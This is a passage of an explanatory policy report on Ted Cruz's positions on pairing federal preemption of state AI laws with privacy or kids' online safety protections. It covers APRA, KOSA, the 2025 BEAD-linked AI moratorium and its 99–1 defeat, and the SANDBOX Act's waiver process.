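# Ted Cruz and Senate Commerce Republicans on combining AI preemption with privacy or kids' safety laws

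## Cruz's record on privacy and kids' safety before the AI preemption fight

Ted Cruz, a Republican senator from Texas, has chaired the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation since January 2025. As chair, he has led the Senate effort to stop states from enforcing their own laws on artificial intelligence (AI). The effort raises the question of whether a bill that overrides state AI laws should, in exchange, include federal privacy or kids' online safety protections.

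Cruz has given different answers on whether to combine AI preemption with privacy or kids' safety laws. In 2025 he tried to override state AI laws through the Republican budget bill, but senators voted 99–1 to remove the provision, according to Roll Call's *Ted Cruz looks to advance Trump AI strategy with new framework* (2025). In July 2026 he said that if Senator Marsha Blackburn, Republican of Tennessee, introduced a kids' privacy bill with narrow AI preemption, he intended to take it up and expected to support it. The insurance trade group NAMIC (2026) called that a pivot. But the same summer he told President Trump that a broader package covering AI preemption and children's online safety had no realistic path through the Senate, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026). His positions in 2024, before the AI fight began,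 partly explain which terms he will accept.

### Preemption, pairing and carve-outs

When a valid federal law conflicts with a state law, the federal law prevails. Lawyers call this preemption. Congress can list in the law what states may no longer do, or leave courts to decide where the conflict lies. It can set a federal "floor", which lets states add stricter rules, or a "ceiling", which does not. In the debate Cruz has led, AI preemption means a federal law that displaces state laws on artificial intelligence or bars states from enforcing them.

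Preemption alone removes state rules without replacing them. A carve-out leaves certain state laws in force, such as those on child safety, while pairing combines preemption with new federal protections. If one state restricts AI companion chatbots for minors and its neighbor does not, a carve-out preserves the first state's rule but does nothing for children in the second. Pairing would protect children in both states, though perhaps less well than the stricter state already protects its own. The White House proposed such a pairing in June 2026, offering to block state AI laws in exchange for passing kids' safety, deepfake and age verification bills, as Stan (2026) reported in *White House offers to trade state AI preemption for federal online safety laws*.

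Overriding state AI laws is a separate matter from overriding state kids' safety laws, and the two often get confused because the word "preemption" covers both. In March 2026, 20 Texas state senators wrote to Cruz and his fellow Texas senator John Cornyn about a House kids' safety bill they considered too weak. They asked for "balanced preemption language," Mitchell (2026) reported in *Texas Lawmakers Demand GOP Fight for Stronger Child Protections Against AI*. Their concern was what a federal kids' law would do to state kids' laws, and it would stand even if Congress never touched a state AI statute. (A state law on chatbots for minors belongs to both categories, which doesn't help.)

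Cruz's views matter more than most senators' because he chairs the Commerce Committee. He decides which bills get a hearing and when the committee holds a markup, the meeting at which members amend a bill and vote on it, so he can stall a bill he dislikes by not scheduling it. When Cruz endorsed a kids' safety bill in May 2026, Rozen (2026), writing for Reuters, called his support significant because his committee typically vets such legislation before the full Senate votes. However, a chairman cannot make the full Senate pass a bill, and he has no say over the House calendar. Any senator, chairman or not, can object when a colleague tries to pass a bill quickly by unanimous consent, and that objection blocks it.

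In 2024 Democrats held the majority, and Maria Cantwell of Washington chaired the Commerce Committee. Cruz was the ranking member, the committee's senior Republican, and had none of the chair's powers.

### The American Privacy Rights Act

The nearest precedent for pairing preemption with new protections comes from privacy law. On April 7, 2024, Cantwell and Representative Cathy McMorris Rodgers, the Washington Republican who chaired the House Energy and Commerce Committee, released a draft of the American Privacy Rights Act, or APRA. It would have given businesses one national standard in place of most state privacy laws, and given consumers federal rights they could enforce in court.

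According to the Congressional Research Service's *The American Privacy Rights Act* (2024), the proposal would let companies collect and use personal data only as far as was necessary and proportionate to provide what a customer had asked for, or for one of 15 permitted purposes. People could see, correct, delete and export their data, and opt out of targeted advertising. Companies would need express consent before transferring sensitive data, including health and financial information, precise location, and information about anyone under 17. The largest data holders would have to assess the effects of their algorithms. State attorneys general would enforce the rules alongside a new bureau in the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency.

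The draft barred states from keeping or enforcing any rule "covered by the provisions" of APRA, with a long list of exceptions that included general consumer protection, employee privacy and health privacy laws. California's privacy agency criticized the clause because it wanted a federal floor that states could exceed, while the U.S. Chamber of Commerce thought the preemption too narrow.

The other hard question was the private right of action, which lets individuals, and not only officials, sue a company for breaking a law. APRA limited this right to certain violations, such as the use of people's sensitive data without consent or security failures that led to a breach. People could recover actual damages and attorneys' fees, but they usually had to notify the company first and give it a chance to fix the problem. They could skip that step if they alleged a "substantial privacy harm." For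 those harms, and for claims involving minors, a company could not enforce an arbitration agreement signed beforehand.

These ideas were not new to Republicans. A predecessor bill with a private right of action had cleared the House committee 53–2 in 2022, although it would have delayed the lawsuits for two years. The Senate Commerce Committee's *What Others Are Saying*, a collection of endorsements that Cantwell's side put out, lists Microsoft and the Center for Democracy and Technology among APRA's supporters and quotes a witness from the conservative Heritage Foundation who praised it for having "teeth."

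### Why Cruz opposed it

Cruz objected within a day. He said he could not support any privacy bill that "empowers trial lawyers," strengthens Big Tech by imposing costs on smaller competitors, or gives the FTC unprecedented power over internet speech and diversity policies, according to Axios' *Early sticking points emerge for privacy bill* (2024). Later that month he told a trade publication that the draft, as written, had "no chance of passing," but he agreed that Congress could pass a privacy law and called the exact language "an open question," as Communications Daily reported in *Cruz Sees 'No Chance' for Privacy Bill; Cantwell Ready to Move*.

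Cruz gave his fullest account on July 11, 2024, at a hearing Cantwell had called on privacy and AI. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz* release of that day contains his prepared remarks. He began by accusing the Biden administration of importing a European model of AI regulation based on "doomsday prophecies," and said specific harms deserved "appropriate and targeted responses." He then objected to APRA's limits on data collection, restrictions on targeted advertising, "uneven preemption standard," private right of action, delegation of power to the FTC, and rules on algorithms. He cast the algorithm rules as speech policing in the name of civil rights.

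Cruz was right that the preemption clause was uneven, as the list of exceptions shows. His objection about the FTC was partly right. The draft created a new bureau and let the agency write rules on some subjects, including data security and the definition of sensitive data, but the Congressional Research Service found no broad power to expand on the bill through regulation. His claim that big companies would gain at small ones' expense is weakened by the exemption for small businesses, though a startup that outgrew the exemption would face the full cost.

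He also said that no red or blue state had enacted a private right of action. California already let victims of data breaches sue, so this is wrong if taken literally. It is close to Cantwell's own view if he meant broad privacy statutes, since she described APRA's right to sue as stronger than anything in state privacy law.

Cruz's complaint about algorithms and civil rights was partly out of date. A revised House text in June had already dropped the civil rights and algorithmic accountability provisions, as the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, noted in its report on the hearing. Cruz may have had the April draft in mind, since Cantwell's committee had not introduced its own bill. The House concession did not soften his opposition.

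At the hearing, Cruz said he supported a nationwide privacy standard as long as Congress, not the FTC, set it. He wanted it to start from state laws like Texas's, which he said gave people control over their data and transparency about its use without burdening small firms or empowering trial lawyers. That would mean a comprehensive national law that individuals could not sue to enforce. The Chamber of Commerce asked for nearly the same thing in *APRA markup cancelation is an opportunity to get privacy right* (2024), naming Texas and Virginia as models. Cruz said he intended to pursue such a law, but he named no bill of his own that would create it.

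Cantwell thought such a law would be hollow. In a conference speech later in 2024, excerpted in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Lays Out Reasons Why Urgency for US National Privacy Standard Will...*, she said people "deserve to have their day in court" and rejected passing "a weak federal bill" without a private right of action. She also made an argument that bears directly on Cruz's dislike of regulators, saying that clear legal lines consumers can enforce in court need less bureaucracy than the European approach. She added that people who had suffered substantial harm should not have to take their case to binding arbitration with the company that may have caused it.

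Cruz and Cantwell disagreed mainly over enforcement. Cruz wanted to restrain both the FTC and private plaintiffs, which would leave much of that work to state attorneys general. His supporters can answer that lawsuits also make companies that did little wrong pay, because settling is cheaper than fighting. Critics accused Cantwell of holding up earlier privacy legislation, as Lima-Strong reported in *Sen. Cantwell wants online privacy law, but critics say she's slowed efforts for years*.

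### How the House stopped the bill

House Republicans stalled APRA. McMorris Rodgers had scheduled a markup for June 27, 2024, but a staffer called it off minutes before it was due to start. The night before, Speaker Mike Johnson and Majority Leader Steve Scalise had met with the committee's Republicans without her, and Scalise had explained his problems with the text, according to the IAPP's *American Privacy Rights Act markup canceled, next US House steps uncertain*. Representative Buddy Carter of Georgia said many of the committee's Republicans remained wary of the bill's right to sue. Scalise also named that provision among his concerns, The Hill reported in *Data privacy bill markup canceled after House leadership opposition*.

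"We needed to regroup," McMorris Rodgers told reporters, according to Axios's *What's next for the American Privacy Rights Act* (2024). She also complained that this was not how the House was supposed to work.

The IAPP's account of APRA's collapse does not mention Cruz. He shared the House leaders' main objection, and his opposition would probably have made the bill harder to pass in the Senate. But he had no power over a House markup, and nothing in these reports suggests that he asked for the cancellation, so saying he killed APRA overstates his role.

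### The kids' bills he backed

While he was fighting APRA, Cruz introduced an internet bill of his own, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, with Senator Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. The act criminalizes publishing sexually explicit images of people without their consent, including AI-generated fakes, and requires platforms to remove such images once a victim notifies them. At the July hearing, Cruz called it "a tailored solution to a real problem." It has since become law, and in September 2026 he called it the only major AI-related bill enacted in the current Congress.

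The Kids Off Social Media Act, which he sponsored with Senator Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, sets a minimum age of 13 for social media. It also bars platforms from using algorithms to target content at users under 17 and requires schools to block social media on federally funded networks and devices. Although the bill deals with one subject, it is not very narrow, because it would change who may hold an account on every major platform. The tech industry group NetChoice made a similar point in *Some Good Ideas, But Privacy, Constitutional Problems Plague the Kids Off Social Media Act*, which objects to a flat ban on young users.

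The Kids Online Safety Act, or KOSA, which Blackburn and Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, first introduced in 2022, was broader still. Its central provision is a duty of care, which would legally require platforms to take reasonable steps to keep their products from contributing to suicide, eating disorders, substance abuse and other harms to minors. Blumenthal said in the Congressional Record's *Kids Online Safety Act* (2024) that the duty was deliberately flexible, so that a startup would not face the same demands as Instagram. The bill also required yearly independent audits. Senator Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, called the duty of care "unprecedented" and predicted a "Pandora's box of unintended consequences" in the Congressional Record's *Eliminate Useless Reports Act of 2024* (2024).

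On July 30, 2024, Cruz voted for KOSA anyway, as part of a package that passed the Senate 91–3. The package also included COPPA 2.0, a bill to update the federal children's privacy law and extend it to teenagers, which Cruz had cosponsored since February. The roll call is in the Congressional Record under *Eliminate Useless Reports Act* (2024), the unrelated bill that Senate leaders used as a vehicle. Paul, Mike Lee of Utah and Ron Wyden of Oregon voted no. Melero (2024) noted in *Senate Passes Bills Aimed at Protecting Children Online* that Wyden, a Democrat, feared people could use KOSA to sue services offering encryption or anonymity. The package went to the House but did not become law before that Congress ended. Cruz's committee approved a new version of KOSA in August 2026.

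### Does "targeted, not comprehensive" describe him?

The phrase, which Cruz's own language at the hearing suggests, fits the TAKE IT DOWN Act well and also fits what he said about AI, but it does not fit his stated position on privacy. Five days before the KOSA vote, he told the Senate that Congress should "enact a comprehensive data privacy bill" and said he intended to continue that work.

That speech, in a second Senate Commerce Committee release headed *Sen. Cruz*, suggests a better explanation. Cruz told colleagues what he and his staff had helped change in the kids' bills over the previous year. KOSA now had an express preemption clause, which he said would limit the "litigation magnet" of differing state laws, and it no longer let the FTC write rules. Both issues had been among his complaints about APRA two weeks earlier, and in KOSA he had got the changes he wanted. The duty of care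 in APRA, which Schatz had praised, was evidently not the obstacle, since Cruz voted for one in KOSA.

So in 2024 Cruz cared less about a bill's scope than about how it would be enforced and whether it displaced state law. He was willing to put new federal duties on technology companies, even open-ended ones, if the same bill displaced state rules and tightly limited regulators' power. KOSA already paired federal protections for kids with preemption of state kids' laws, and he took credit for the preemption. He had not yet had to say whether he would accept a similar trade for preempting state AI laws.

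His actions as chairman, though, tend to support the narrower reading. He reintroduced the Kids Off Social Media Act as one of his first moves in early 2025, the committee soon approved it, and he promised to move "similar measures" quickly, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Commerce Committee Advances Cruz-Led Bipartisan Legislation to Improve Kids' Online Safety*. APRA had expired with the old Congress that January, and as of February 2026 nobody had reintroduced it.

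## The 2025 moratorium on state AI laws and its broadband funding condition

Cruz first attempted AI preemption in the summer of 2025, through the tax and spending package that President Trump called the One Big Beautiful Bill. He tried to stop states from enforcing their AI laws for ten years, and later for five. He rewrote the proposal several times to satisfy the Senate's budget rules and doubters in his own party. The rewrites changed which laws a state could keep and what broadband funding it might lose for enforcing its AI laws. No version offered a trade like the one in KOSA, because none created a federal protection for people whose state protection would lapse.

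### Why a ban became a funding condition

The moratorium started in the House, which passed it 215–214 on May 22, 2025, as part of the larger bill. It would have barred state and local governments for ten years from enforcing "any law or regulation limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems in interstate commerce, according to the law firm DLA Piper. States could still have passed such laws. Shortly before the vote, House Republicans added an exemption for state laws that impose criminal penalties, IAPP reported.

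That text was unlikely to survive in the Senate. Republicans held 53 seats, and an ordinary bill needs 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, so they were using budget reconciliation, which lets the Senate pass tax and spending bills by a simple majority. Its main restriction is the Byrd rule, which requires every provision to relate directly to the budget. The Senate parliamentarian, who advises on the chamber's rules, reviews the provisions, and any that fail need 60 votes to stay in. A flat ban on enforcing state laws neither raises nor spends money. Senator Bernie Moreno of Ohio, a Republican on Cruz's committee, told reporters "you can't have a patchwork of 50 states," but he was unsure the House ban could get through Senate procedure, according to Fortune (2025).

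Cruz attached the moratorium to a federal grant program. The Byrd rule allows a policy requirement if it is a "necessary term or condition" of federal spending, as *Two Byrd Rule Problems With the AI Moratorium* (2025), by Institute for Law & AI lawyers Arnold and Bullock, explains. He chose the $42.45 billion Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD) program, which Congress set up in 2021 to connect rural and hard-to-reach homes to the internet. Cruz said in Privacy Daily's *Paul Joins Growing Republican Senate Opposition to AI Moratorium Proposal* (2025) that his version had a better chance of surviving the parliamentarian's review, and "that's why we introduced it that way."

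Reconciliation also made it harder to pair preemption with privacy or kids' safety laws. Like a ban on state laws, a duty of care for online platforms or a right to delete personal data has little to do with the budget. The Byrd rule would probably have kept KOSA or a privacy law out of the same bill, even if Cruz had wanted to include one. He gave up most of his ability to offer federal protections in return for preemption when he chose a process that needed only Republican votes.

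Cruz also did not hold a markup of the committee's part of the bill, although Cantwell, by now the ranking member, and her fellow Democrats asked for one. Cantwell told Privacy Daily that some Republicans on the committee opposed the moratorium.

### What the two June texts required

Cruz released his first version on June 5. It added $500 million to BEAD and let states spend BEAD money on AI infrastructure as well as broadband. A state could receive the new money only if it paused enforcement of its AI laws for ten years, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Budget Reconciliation Title Section-by-Section*. The pause did not cover laws that made AI easier to deploy or requirements under a "generally applicable law," meaning one that treats AI like anything else.

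The liberal think tank Center for American Progress (2025) read the text differently, arguing that it mentioned BEAD only in passing and that the ban would have bound every state whether or not it took the money. The center also noted that Cruz had left out the House's exemption for criminal laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Senate Budget Bill Attempts to Tie BEAD Funds to AI Regulation* (2025) reported that the bill would let the Commerce Department take back existing BEAD grants from states that regulated AI companies.

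On June 25 Cruz published a revision and called it voluntary. His committee said in a statement that a state would have to pause enforcement "if and only if" it chose to accept a share of the $500 million, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Cruz Revises AI Moratorium, Claims it Doesn't Target BEAD Funding* (2025). His office told the publication that the government had already committed all the older BEAD money, and that the Congressional Budget Office had confirmed the condition applied only to the new funds.

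Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick made this harder to believe. He posted the same day that the bill would create "a single national standard for AI" and end the chaos of 50 different state laws. An optional grant program would do that only if practically every state felt it had to join. (The bill contained no national standard, either.)

### $500 million or $42.45 billion

In *Impacts of Section 0012 AI Moratorium Provisions on BEAD Funding*, Cantwell argued that all of BEAD was still at stake. The Commerce Department had committed the $42.45 billion to the states, but the states had not yet committed it to the companies that would build the networks. The revised text also put conditions on money going to those companies, and she took this to mean that the moratorium would freeze the money.

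Her example was Utah, which had $317 million in BEAD money and a law requiring businesses to disclose when customers are dealing with generative AI. On her reading, Utah would have to certify that it was complying with the moratorium even if it wanted none of the new $500 million, and it could not pay its contractors until it had done so. The Commerce Department could also withdraw the $317 million and offer it back with the moratorium attached.

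In *The AI Moratorium*, Bullock and Arnold (2025) took a position between those of the two senators. They agreed with Cruz that the funding condition itself covered only money made available after the bill became law. But a separate clause let the department withdraw "grant funds" from any state that broke the moratorium, and that clause was not limited to the new money. A state that accepted any share of the $500 million and later violated the terms, even unintentionally, could therefore lose its whole BEAD award. A state that refused the new money faced less risk, but if the department took back its grant for some other reason, such as poor performance, the moratorium would apply when the department awarded the money again.

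By June 30 the gap between the two sides had narrowed. Cruz's office maintained that states could lose existing BEAD funding only if they took the extra money, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Cruz, Cantwell Still at Odds on AI Moratorium and BEAD Funding* (2025). In effect, this conceded that a state taking the money would risk much more than its share of the $500 million. Texas had $3.3 billion in BEAD money, the largest allocation of any state, according to Tech Policy Press. If the new fund had followed the old formula, Texas would have received about $39 million, and accepting it would have put the $3.3 billion at risk. Cruz was probably right that a state could decline, but his $500 million figure badly understated the risk to a state that accepted.

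The parliamentarian did not resolve this. She had already approved Cruz's rewrite of the House ban, as Mintz's *Senate Parliamentarian Approves Ted Cruz's Rewritten 10-Year State AI Law Moratorium* (2025) reported. On June 27 she again found that the provision complied with the Byrd rule. "The issue is settled," Cruz said. Her finding allowed the provision to stay in a bill needing only a simple majority, but a parliamentarian's advice does not bind a court that later interprets the law.

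Arnold and Bullock also thought she had not ruled on a second problem. Cruz's text said that no participating state "may enforce" its AI laws, and courts have treated similar wording in other statutes as permission for companies to sue. An AI company could probably have sued a state to block its law without waiting for the Commerce Department to act, even though Cruz had opposed APRA partly because it let individuals sue companies.

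### What happened to kids' safety and privacy laws

Cruz responded to concerns about children and privacy by saying that the moratorium would not affect ordinary laws. States could keep their "tech-neutral" laws, "including laws on privacy, child online safety," and child sexual abuse material, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Conservatives, Little Tech, and Business Leaders Voice Support*. A ban on deceptive advertising, for example, is tech-neutral because it applies equally whether a person or a program writes the advertisement.

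This fairly described many older laws, but states had written much of their newer protection specifically for automated systems. Cantwell's *Summary of AI Moratorium Provisions and Impacts on State Laws* lists, among the provisions at risk, the right to opt out of profiling, which is the use of automated processing to predict things like a person's health, finances or behavior. Seventeen states had such a right in their privacy laws. Cantwell expected the parts of those laws that applied to AI to be lost and the rest to survive. One of the 17 states was Texas, whose privacy law Cruz had offered as a national model a year earlier.

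She made a similar distinction between laws on sexually explicit deepfakes, saying the exemption for criminal penalties would save a law that sent offenders to prison but not one that let victims sue. Texas state senator Angela Paxton, a Republican, went further, saying her state would be unable to enforce its new protections against AI-generated child pornography, according to The Texas Tribune. Cruz's committee said states could still enforce laws against such material. Whether Texas could have done so would have depended on whether a court considered its particular law tech-neutral.

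### The compromise with Blackburn

Among Republicans, Cruz worked hardest to win over Blackburn. She had long championed kids' online safety and represents Nashville's music industry, which feared AI copies of its singers' voices. She first proposed a two-year pause, which Cruz dismissed, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation. On June 29, they agreed on five years.

The new text also exempted several kinds of state law, including laws on unfair or deceptive practices, child online safety, child sexual abuse material, and the protection of a person's "name, image, voice, or likeness." These laws were exempt only if they could address AI "without undue or disproportionate burden" on it, a limit quoted in full in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Ranking Member Cantwell Says Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment Does Nothing*.

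Lawyers disagreed about what the limit covered. It came at the end of a long list, just after a reference to "a body of common law," which is law made by judges through their decisions. If the limit applied only to the common law, the named carve-outs would not be subject to it. Arnold and Bullock (2025), in *The AI Moratorium*, thought it more likely applied to everything on the list, partly because of the placement of a comma. They also pointed out that the common law is general by nature and hardly needs such a limit, while a statute written with AI in mind might well fail to meet it.

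In *The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward*, the R Street Institute, a think tank that supported the moratorium, argued that the test was not a loophole for companies and that states were more likely to abuse the exemption by regulating AI under another name. But it also said the carve-outs merely clarified "what was already true," since the earlier text had exempted generally applicable laws. If R Street was right, Blackburn had won little new protection for children, and her main gain was shortening the moratorium by five years.

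Axios (2025) reported that much of the pushback concerned language making states prove that their laws passed the test. But the clause does not assign the burden of proof, so a court would also have had to decide that, probably after a company sued.

### Two state laws under four texts

Tennessee's ELVIS Act, passed in 2024, protects a person's voice, real or simulated, against unauthorized commercial use. State legislation on chatbots used by minors is another useful test case. Minnesota was considering a bill to stop companion chatbot platforms from letting minors use them for "recreational purposes," and a New York proposal would have required chatbots to give out suicide hotline information when a conversation turned to self-harm.

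| Text | Tennessee's ELVIS Act | A state law on chatbots used by minors |
|---|---|---|
| House ban, May 22 | At risk, unless a court found it generally applicable | Unenforceable, apart from any criminal penalties |
| Cruz's first text, June 5 | Same risk if Tennessee took the money, or regardless on the Center for American Progress's reading | Unenforceable on the same terms, with no criminal exemption |
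| Cruz's revision, June 25 | Safe according to Cruz's committee, still at risk according to Tennessee's attorney general | Unenforceable in a state that took the money |
| Compromise, June 29 | Named as a protected type of law, but subject to the burden test | Arguably named under "child online safety," but subject to the same test |

The ELVIS Act is the harder case. Tennessee could have argued that the law is generally applicable because a human impersonator can break it as easily as a computer can. But Arnold and Bullock wrote that laws of this kind almost exclusively target AI and that AI companies would bear nearly all the burden. They concluded that the compromise would most likely have failed to protect the laws Blackburn wanted to save. Tennessee's attorney general, Jonathan Skrmetti, had said before the compromise that the moratorium still posed too much risk to the ELVIS Act and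 to his state's privacy law.

The Minnesota bill was not tech-neutral, because it applied only to chatbots. Under the compromise, its supporters would have had to persuade a court that any child online safety law counts as generally applicable, and that keeping minors off a product is not an undue burden on the company selling it. New York's hotline rule would have been easier to defend because it costs little. But the test was "undue *or* disproportionate," and even a cheap rule is arguably disproportionate if it applies only to AI. Cantwell said that states could not have put such laws into effect at all, which was probably right about Minnesota's bill but too confident about New York's.

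### Who was for it and who was against

Supporters argued that companies could not reasonably follow 50 sets of rules and that trying to would help China. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told Cruz at a May hearing that it was "very difficult to imagine" complying with them all. The American Innovators Network, which represents startups, said that a patchwork of state rules was a barrier to entry for companies with very little money. The Consumer Technology Association wanted the moratorium to give Congress room to write a national framework. That approach would block state laws before federal protections were in place, and the moratorium's text did not require Congress to write the framework.

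The moratorium drew unusually broad opposition. Forty state attorneys general, 17 Republican governors and legislators from all 50 states opposed it, according to the law firm Covington's blog Inside Privacy. Critics in Washington ranged from the Center for American Progress to the Heritage Foundation. On Steve Bannon's show, the conservative activist Mike Davis called the moratorium "AI amnesty" for "trillion-dollar Big Tech monopolists," according to the Associated Press' *How a GOP rift over tech regulation doomed a ban*. Some opponents distrusted large technology companies, while others mainly cared about states' rights.

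Republicans on the Commerce Committee were split too. Moreno supported the goal. Blackburn led the opposition, and Jerry Moran of Kansas looked likely to vote against the moratorium, according to News From The States. Deb Fischer of Nebraska spent much of the summer negotiating with Cruz over a different part of his text, on radio spectrum auctions. Outside the committee, Josh Hawley, Rand Paul and Ron Johnson opposed the moratorium, and John Cornyn was concerned about its effect on Texas's new AI law.

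### The collapse

The deal lasted about a day. On Monday night, June 30, Blackburn withdrew her support, saying the language was "not acceptable to those who need these protections the most." She said Congress could not block states from protecting their citizens until it passed "federally preemptive legislation" such as KOSA and an online privacy framework, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Senate Scraps AI Moratorium* (2025).

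As the word "preemptive" indicates, Blackburn was willing for Congress to override state laws, but she wanted it to pass a replacement first. She developed this position into her own bill in 2026. She doubted that a pause on state laws would lead Congress to pass a replacement. On the Senate floor, she listed measures that Congress had failed to pass, including an online privacy law and the NO FAKES Act, a bill against unauthorized digital copies of people, and said, "But you know who has passed it? It is our states."

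Jim Steyer, who runs the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, made the same complaint, saying the moratorium offered "nothing in return at the federal level" (Brown and O'Brien, 2025, *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*).

Cruz told the Senate that his agreement with Blackburn "protected kids and protected the rights of creative artists," that Trump had called it "terrific," and that it would have passed easily if she had not backed out. He blamed "outside interests" and named opponents including China, California governor Gavin Newsom, a teachers' union leader, and "transgender groups and radical left-wing groups." Brown and O'Brien noted that he left out the many Republican governors, attorneys general and state legislators who had also opposed him. Blackburn herself is a conservative from Tennessee, and 17 Republican governors were on her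 side.

Shortly after 4 a.m. on July 1, the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the moratorium. Blackburn and Cantwell led the amendment, and Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Susan Collins, a Maine Republican, cosponsored it. Communications Daily's *Senate Sends Reconciliation Package Back to House With 800 MHz Pipeline* reported that the amendment struck the entire section, including the $500 million. Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican who opposed the wider budget bill, cast the only no vote.

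Cruz voted to remove the moratorium. He did not explain the vote in his reported remarks, but he had already withdrawn the compromise and admitted defeat, and voting no would only have shown how few allies he had left. Because the outcome was already settled, the 99–1 count is a poor measure of how senators felt about the moratorium. Most of the 47 Democrats had opposed it from the start, so a handful of Republicans was enough to defeat it. Once Blackburn withdrew her support, the other Republicans had no reason to defend a lost and unpopular provision at four in the morning. Steyer thought it might have survived a vote held only hours earlier.

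Trump signed the budget bill on July 4, 2025, without the moratorium. That December he revived the broadband condition, ordering the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency to make an estimated $21 billion in BEAD money conditional on states dropping AI rules his administration considered "onerous." Lawfare argued that the BEAD statute does not clearly allow this. Cruz's text would have added such a condition to the statute.

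## The September 2025 AI framework and the SANDBOX Act

On September 10, 2025, ten weeks after the 99–1 vote, Cruz released a broader framework for AI law with five "pillars" and introduced the SANDBOX Act, the only part of the framework he had turned into a bill. The framework again called for AI preemption, without tying it to any new federal protection. The bill would let companies get exemptions from federal rules, possibly including rules that protect children.

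### The five pillars

Nextgov's *Cruz unveils new AI framework as blueprint for future legislation* (2025) lists the framework's five pillars as unleashing American innovation, protecting free speech, preventing a patchwork of burdensome AI regulation, stopping "nefarious" uses of AI against Americans, and defending human dignity. Under each pillar, Cruz listed actions for Congress, such as speeding up permits for data centers. Most of these actions would reduce regulation.

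His item on state laws was headed "Clarify Federal Standards to Prevent Burdensome State AI Regulations," as quoted in *Ted Cruz Has a Detailed Plan to Loosen AI Regulations* (Kraus, 2026). The heading could describe a law that sets nationwide rules for AI companies, or one that stops states from acting and sets no rules at all. Roll Call reported that Cruz did not say at a hearing that day what a federal standard would contain. But he reaffirmed his support for a moratorium (Erwin, *Senator Cruz Leads on AI*) and vowed to revive the ten-year version (Biometric Update, *Senator Cruz faces obstacles in bid to preempt state AI standards*), which suggests that he still wanted to stop the states first.

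On children, the framework called on Congress to "Expand Take It Down Act Principles to Safeguard American Schoolchildren." Kraus found it unclear what this would mean in practice, since the TAKE IT DOWN Act already protects schoolchildren from sexually explicit deepfakes. The proposal is much narrower than the duty of care Cruz had voted for in KOSA. Erwin, who supported the plan, called the policies under this pillar "appropriately narrow." In his prepared opening statement, published by the Senate Commerce Committee, Cruz illustrated the same pillar with scams aimed at senior citizens and did not mention children.

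None of the action items in these accounts is a privacy law, although Cruz had told the Senate a year earlier that Congress should pass a comprehensive one. The plan included opening federal datasets to companies that train AI models. Senator Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, asked at the hearing how the administration would keep such data secure, Roll Call reported. He pointed out that the Social Security Administration's chief data officer had just resigned over the agency's data practices.

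Preemption did not depend on the item about schoolchildren or any other item on the list. Cruz called the list "not exhaustive" and a starting point for discussion, so he could still have combined preemption with protections for children later. Erwin expected the pillars to end up in one package. A package that joined preemption to a wider TAKE IT DOWN Act would technically do that, but states would give up their AI laws on many subjects in return for a federal law on one.

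### How the SANDBOX Act would work

In a regulatory sandbox, a government suspends certain rules for a company while the company tests a product under supervision. Britain started one for financial technology in 2016, and Utah opened one to all industries in 2021, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Unveils AI Policy Framework to Strengthen American AI Leadership*. Cruz proposed a federal sandbox for AI, run by the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. Its director, Michael Kratsios, backed the idea when he testified at the September hearing.

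The U.S. Senate's *SANDBOX Act* (2025) would let any company subject to federal jurisdiction ask the government to waive or modify rules, if the company had a business in the United States or planned to set one up. The company would have to name each rule, explain why it wanted the change, and describe a benefit to consumers, jobs, economic opportunity, AI innovation or its own efficiency. It would also have to explain how the benefits outweighed the foreseeable risks and how it would reduce those risks.

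The science office would have 14 days to forward the application to the agency that enforces the rule. The agency would consult outside experts and decide within 90 days, with one possible 30-day extension. If the agency missed its deadline, the director would presume it had no objection. An agency that refused would have to describe the harm it feared, estimate how likely it was, and explain why it could not approve part of the request.

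The company could then appeal to the director, who would have 60 days to decide whether the company had dealt with the agency's concerns. If he thought it had, he could grant the waiver over the agency's objection. He could also propose waivers himself, for any company to use. If an agency rejected one of his proposals, he would decide his own appeal, as Kraus pointed out.

A waiver would take effect only after the company signed an agreement on how it would limit the risks. It would last two years, and the company could renew it four times, for up to ten years in total. The director would have to grant each renewal unless circumstances had materially changed or the company had broken the agreement and failed to fix the problem. During the waiver, the company would have to report harmful incidents within 72 hours, keep records, and tell the public about the risks of using a product still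 in testing.

Consumers would keep any existing right to sue for actual damages or a court order. Cruz had fought the private right of action in APRA, but preserving existing rights is easier for businesses to accept than creating new ones. That protection would not help someone harmed by a violation of a rule that only government agencies can enforce.

The bill includes a fast route for making waivers permanent. Each year the director would send Congress a list of federal rules to repeal or amend. If a committee did not act on the resulting resolution within ten legislative days, the resolution would move forward anyway, and the Senate could pass it by a simple majority. The list could include rules that agencies had refused to waive. A repeal would apply to every company, including those that had never tested anything in the sandbox.

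The SANDBOX Act covers only federal rules, and it directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy to share information with similar state programs and accept joint applications. A company with a federal waiver would still have to obey state laws such as Tennessee's ELVIS Act. But if Congress passed the bill and a moratorium on state AI laws, a company could avoid both a federal rule and the state law that might otherwise have applied in its place.

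### A waiver from the children's privacy rule

The FTC's children's privacy rule requires online services aimed at children under 13 to get a parent's consent before collecting a child's personal information. A company that sells a talking AI toy might want to improve the toy's speech recognition by recording children without asking their parents.

The company could apply because the bill's definition of the rules open to waiver includes "any rule the adoption of which is expressly required by statute," and Congress ordered the FTC to write this one in a 1998 law. The sandbox could not waive the 1998 law itself. But that law mainly forbids companies to collect children's data in ways that violate the FTC's rule, so suspending the rule would remove most of what the law prohibits.

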